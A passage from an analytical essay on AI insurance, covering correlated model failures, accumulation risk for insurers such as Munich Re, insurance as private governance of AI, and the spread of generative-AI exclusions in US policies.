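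An event outside AI can also make many models fail at once. Munich Re's *Generating content with AI* page summarizes a Financial Times report on US mortgage lenders exploring insurance against errors by AI credit screening. The insurance would cover extra defaults caused by the model's mistakes, but not those caused by a downturn. But a recession could make many credit models wrong at the same time, and the insurer would have to work out which defaults the models' mistakes had caused.

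Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, measured how far models' errors coincide in three scenarios.

- **Different models, same data.** They trained several kinds of model to predict Californian house prices, and tested them on 4,128 cases. All the correlations between the models' errors were positive, and some exceeded 0.7, which the researchers treated as strong. For image recognition, with 2,000 training images and 500 test images, similar types of model made similar errors but different types often did not. Eight language models trained further on financial news showed more widespread correlations than the image models.
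- **Same model type, different inputs.** They built eight versions of one house-price model, each without one of the input variables. The errors had moderate to strong correlations. The four most similar versions all kept location and median income, the most useful variables.
- **Same foundation model, different tasks.** They adapted image and language models to four tasks each. Foundation models that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The pattern was weaker between sorting news by topic and detecting sentiment or emotion.

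These results make it unsafe to assume that models fail independently, but they don't give an insurer a correlation to use in pricing. In the first two scenarios, the models answered the same questions, whereas two insured vendors usually serve different customers. The third compares average performance across only about eight foundation models of each kind. It shows that applications share the general quality of the model they are built on, but not that they fail at the same time. The researchers also used small samples and did not try to make the models as accurate as possible.

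Insurance claims could be more or less correlated than errors. Two models' unrelated mistakes largely average out over a year, but a bad update to a shared foundation model could push both models below their thresholds.

Even a modest correlation makes a large difference. For N policies, each with a probability p of a claim and the same correlation ρ between any two, the expected number of claims is Np and the standard deviation is

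√( N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] )

With 100 policies and a 5% chance of a claim on each, the insurer should expect five claims a year whatever the correlation.

| Correlation between any two policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 12.1 |

Selling more policies would not solve the problem. With 10,000 policies and a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation would be about 239% of the expected number of claims, almost the same as with 100 policies. If the 10,000 policies were independent, it would be only about 4%.

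A correlation of 0.3 could arise if a bad update came, on average, one year in 20. In that year 57 of the 100 policies would have a claim, compared with about two in other years. An insurer would then have a 66% chance of going eight years without a bad update. Munich Re has sold AI insurance for about eight years, so even a good claims record would be weak evidence about accumulation.

### Limiting the total loss

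An insurer that doesn't know the correlation can still contain this exposure by capping what it pays. aiSure policies have limits, such as the €15 million maximum on those sold through Mosaic. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, notes that insurers adding generative AI cover to existing policies typically attach lower limits or extra conditions.

A limit of €15 million on each of the 100 policies would cap the insurer's losses at €1.5 billion a year, but it wouldn't make it less likely that all 100 policies have claims in the same year. If every claim reached the limit, the bad year would cost about €855 million and an ordinary year about €34 million.

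When a vendor gives each customer a guarantee, the insurer's potential losses can also grow during the year as the vendor adds customers. With a limit of €100,000 per guarantee, growth from 10 customers to 1,000 would raise the insurer's maximum loss from €1 million to €100 million, unless the policy also had an overall limit.

The Edinburgh Futures Institute suggests charging for AI insurance by the decision or by the call to a model, so that the premium grows with this exposure. This would stop a fast-growing vendor from getting extra cover for free, but the insurer would still need capital for the bad year. In the example above, premiums equal to expected losses would bring in €75 million a year. If the bad year came first, the insurer would be €780 million short.

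The insurer could learn from regular reports how much each client uses its model, how well the model performs and which foundation model it runs on. It could then cap the number of policies that depend on any one foundation model. If the 100 policies were split evenly among five foundation models, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups, the standard deviation would fall from 12.1 to 5.6. But assuming no correlation between groups is optimistic, since Li and colleagues found widespread correlations among the errors of language models from different developers.

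It is unclear how much of this Munich Re does. In the FAQ it advertises "flexible limits" but does not mention volume pricing or a duty to report. In Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, von Gablenz mentioned "accumulation controls" but did not describe them. As a reinsurer, Munich Re could also lose money on the same bad update through other insurers' policies. It may not know which foundation models those policyholders use. An update can also cause losses before Munich Re receives the next report and can pause the cover.

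## Can insurance act as private governance of AI?

Near the end of its whitepaper, Munich Re claims that insurers' risk assessments could produce "much-needed industry standards" and make AI safer "without unnecessary overregulation". The whitepaper does not name a standard, explain how one insurer's private review would become an industry-wide rule, or identify the regulation it considers unnecessary. Legal scholars call the general idea "regulation by insurance" and have long disagreed about how often it works.

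### How an insurer could make AI safer

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem called moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

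Insurers can charge safer clients less, require safeguards as a condition of cover, inspect their clients, or refuse to insure them. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases each plant's premium partly on the results.

Suppose an AI vendor expects to pay its customers $200,000 a year for its model's errors, and a monitoring system costing $50,000 would cut this to $120,000. Without insurance, the vendor gains $30,000 by buying the system. With full cover at a fixed premium, the vendor would spend $50,000 and gain nothing. If the insurer checks for the system and lowers the premium by $80,000, the vendor gains $30,000 again, so the insurer has only restored the incentive that its policy removed.

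The insurer can make the vendor safer than it would be without insurance only by correcting some other problem. A common one is that a company is too small to pay for the harm it might cause. For example, a start-up with $2 million in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the start-up expects to lose only $20,000. A $200,000 safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected harm but save the start-up only $10,000. If the start-up had to insure the full $100 million at a price that reflected the risk, the safeguard would save it $500,000 in premiums. But it has no financial reason to buy that much insurance, so Trout argues that the law would have to require it.

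aiSure is voluntary, and vendors buy it mainly to reassure customers. Trout thinks insurers can clearly help here, because customers often can't judge a product's safety and an insurer with its own money at stake is a credible judge. This could help reliable vendors win business even if no vendor improves its model.

Monitoring can also change behaviour. Trout cites a study of US car insurance in which safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount. Those who accepted it then became 30% safer still.

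### Skyscrapers, electricity and cyberattacks

Munich Re supports its case with a quotation attributed to Henry Ford, who supposedly said that New York would have no skyscrapers without insurance, because no businessman would invest millions in such a building when "a single spark could reduce it to ashes". Munich Re's source is a 2023 article on the website of Mapfre, another insurer, which is weak evidence that Ford said it. Even if he did, the quotation is about insurance making people willing to build, not about making buildings safer. If insurance led companies to use more AI without making it safer, total harm could rise.

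Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against written safety standards, is a better precedent. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), insurers founded it in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. The paper cites it as evidence that insurers can work together on safety, and calls for insurers to take account of similar standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

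However, an electrical device usually keeps the design the laboratory tested, while an AI application can change whenever its foundation model does. Trout and Koyejo's group also warn that AI is changing too quickly for insurers to rely on past losses. They recommend testing performance directly, much as Munich Re does. But Munich Re's criteria are private, and a standard has to be one that other companies can read and follow. AIUC has come closer to offering one. According to Leung and colleagues, it links its AI liability insurance, with limits of $50 million, to an audit against a standard called AIUC-1.

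Cyber insurance has a mixed record. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping make multi-factor authentication an industry standard. But Trout also cites research by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about their clients' security. This reduced the clients' legal liability but increased the risk of harm.

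Cyber insurance has been profitable. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet US cyber claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. This suggests that insurers priced the market as a whole well enough, partly by excluding or capping catastrophic losses, but it does not show that their clients became more secure.

### Can insurers tell careful companies from careless ones?

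Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are sceptical that insurers can do much to make AI safer. As Trout summarises their argument, the record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company and will instead rely on features that are easy to check, such as its size and sector. If two vendors have the same revenue and customers but only one tests each update before release, both may pay the same premium, so the careful vendor gets no reward for its testing.

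This objection is stronger for developers of general-purpose models than for most of Munich Re's clients. Munich Re can test those clients' models before setting a premium, but no comparable test covers everything a general-purpose model might do.

Trout agrees that pricing will be difficult but replies that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces losses. Cyber insurers did this with multi-factor authentication. He imagines AI insurers requiring protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

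He also argues that crude premiums can reduce the amount of risky activity, even if they don't make each use safer. Suppose an insurer charges 10 cents per automated decision because each one causes 10 cents of harm on average. A company then has a reason to stop automating decisions that are worth less than 10 cents to it, whether or not the insurer can tell how careful the company is. This only works if the company buys the insurance and the premium is roughly right on average.

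Requiring safeguards may not reduce harm. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff on the Institute for Law & AI's website, an AIUC employee asked whether outside checks would turn into "box-ticking exercises" and whether insurers would reduce harm or "merely shield their policyholders from liability". An insurer that covers lawsuits can save money by doing either. aiSure's performance cover leaves less room for legal manoeuvres because it does not depend on fault, but its cover for discrimination and copyright claims lacks this advantage.

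Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer pays to improve its clients' practices, a competitor can offer those clients a lower premium the next year.

### Why small errors say little about catastrophes

Most of the losses Munich Re insures are frequent, modest and measurable. Trout expects insurance to have the least effect on safety in such cases, because customers already avoid products that often fail. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies' environmental performance worse, while cover for severe accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm.

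But insurers learn little about catastrophes by testing for ordinary errors. A model that caused a disaster once in every 10 million queries would have a 99.9% chance of getting through a 10,000-query test without one. At a billion queries a year, it would cause about 100 disasters annually. The losses could also far exceed the €15 million limit on aiSure policies sold through Mosaic, since Trout counts losses as catastrophic starting at $100 million.

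A company also cannot insure itself against harm it causes on purpose. If a malicious user causes the harm, a performance guarantee compensates only the customers who hold it, and the victims may have no connection to the vendor or its customers.

Trout proposes a law requiring the few most advanced AI developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. Developers could not meet it by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. He would prefer them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, because mutuals tend to be better at preventing losses. He doesn't expect ordinary insurers to offer much more than $500 million of coverage. In his view, private governance of the worst AI risks needs more regulation, whereas Munich Re presents insurance as a way to avoid some regulation.

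### Silent AI

Many businesses may already have some insurance against AI losses without knowing it. Munich Re uses the term "silent AI" for losses that may fall under ordinary policies written and priced without AI in mind. For example, general liability insurance might pay if an AI-controlled machine injured a bystander, and employment practices insurance might pay if hiring software discriminated. Insurers could face claims they never priced, and businesses could find out only after a loss that they have no cover.

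Munich Re's whitepaper says that ordinary policies "seldom" excluded AI. One trade report on the paper said the opposite, but Munich Re confirmed the original statement in a follow-up later in 2024. The follow-up, *Mind the Gap*, says that the market had not yet begun to exclude AI losses expressly.

Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* analyses 137 AI-related lawsuits, mostly American and dating back to 2004, from a volunteer-maintained database at George Washington University. Many early cases concerned due process or privacy, while discrimination and copyright claims became more common later. These figures are of limited use for setting premiums because the database may be incomplete and most of the cases were unresolved, so Munich Re could not estimate the damages.

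The team thought most underwriters would accept claims for physical injury and property damage under ordinary policies. It was less certain about copyright claims and regulatory fines, and it considered discrimination and purely financial losses underinsured. For example, technology liability policies often require the product to have "failed", and a chatbot that is usually right but occasionally invents an answer probably hasn't failed in that sense.

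The coverage gaps that Munich Re found closely match the insurance it sells. Its examples of a bank whose model overvalues houses and a carmaker whose AI adjusts axles badly resemble those it gives for its own product, aiSure. It also predicted that ordinary policies would start to exclude AI, and noted that similar exclusions had increased sales of cyber insurance. Munich Re therefore stood to gain if other insurers did exclude AI.

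### The exclusions arrive

Munich Re's prediction soon began to come true. In July 2025, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many US insurers use, published six forms for excluding generative AI, according to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. They took effect in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes their definition of generative AI, which includes any trained model that can "create content or responses". This clearly covers a chatbot, but it is less clear whether a fraud detector's score would count as a "response".

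The insurer W. R. Berkley filed what Leung and colleagues call an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals. Insurers of architects and engineers have introduced exclusions for AI-generated drawings and specifications.

Regulators have mostly allowed insurers to exclude AI losses. State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to do so by April 2026, according to reporting by The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were in force.

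These records don't show how many policies contain the exclusions. An insurer that files the same form in 49 states can produce 49 records, and it may not add the form to every policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that it might not be clear how widely insurers are using the exclusions until policies come up for renewal.

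### Counting what insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products to map the market. Fourteen of the products offer affirmative cover, meaning they explicitly cover AI errors. The rest are six ordinary types of insurance and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material, using language models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion.

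| Public position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The 52.7% does not measure how much AI risk is insured, because more than half of the products in the study were included because they offer AI cover, and a start-up's new policy counts as much as the entire market for ordinary cyber insurance. Leung and colleagues also accepted insurers' marketing as evidence. If a product page named hallucination, they counted that risk as covered without seeing the contract, so they consider their figure for affirmative cover an upper bound.

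The count of exclusions may be too low. The researchers coded W. R. Berkley's wording as excluding 39 threats but Verisk's as excluding only three, because they counted only the threats that Verisk's wording directly captures. If Verisk's also excluded 39, the share of exclusions could rise from about 20% to 26%.

They counted aiSure as covering 12 of the 55 threats, compared with 44 for AIUC's policy. Covering fewer threats does not necessarily make aiSure the worse policy, since its trigger is relatively precise. In a companion study, they compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Public records probably miss many cases of drift, because companies have little reason to announce that their models have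 become less accurate. Munich Re's hotel-booking claims, for example, came from a private contract.

### Does excluding AI govern it?

CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States, and that it regulates "by withdrawal", because many businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure. This is plausible where a customer, lender or law requires insurance. For example, a contractor might have to stop using AI on a project if its client insisted on full cover.

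By itself, an exclusion for AI losses leaves a business free to use AI but makes it responsible for those losses. This removes the moral hazard of being insured and gives a company that can afford the losses more reason to be careful. But a small company could go bankrupt and leave its victims without compensation. An exclusion also doesn't specify which safeguards to adopt, and it applies equally to careful and careless users.

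The evidence that uninsured risk slows adoption is indirect. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. Worry about errors is different from being unable to insure against them. According to the same report, business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025, although most of that year passed before the new exclusions took effect.

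Exclusions could still lead to better practice if businesses responded by buying AI insurance that came with inspections and conditions. But such cover is not always available. According to Rosanes, no insurer licensed under the states' standard system offered contractors an equivalent product.

### Inspections and public audits

Public rules can reach companies that don't want insurance. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Munich Re examines only companies that apply for cover, many of them start-ups with narrow products, and a company that fails its review can still sell the product without insurance.

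An insurer has a financial reason to look for problems, because it pays if it misses them, but it also wants to sell the policy. An audit doesn't cover losses, so it cannot replace insurance, but the two could support each other. Insurers once lobbied the US government to make airbags mandatory, and Trout suggests that private insurance requirements can serve as a trial for later regulation.

Insurers can govern AI in this way only if their demands change what developers do. Trout's example of a demand for protection against prompt injection is hypothetical. Neither Munich Re's whitepaper nor its *Mind the Gap* gives an example of a developer that changed its model or safeguards to get cover. Munich Re's favourable review of Fraugster's software shows that an insurer can choose a good client, but not that it can improve one. A better test would compare the change in vendors' error rates after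 they bought insurance with the change at similar vendors that didn't.
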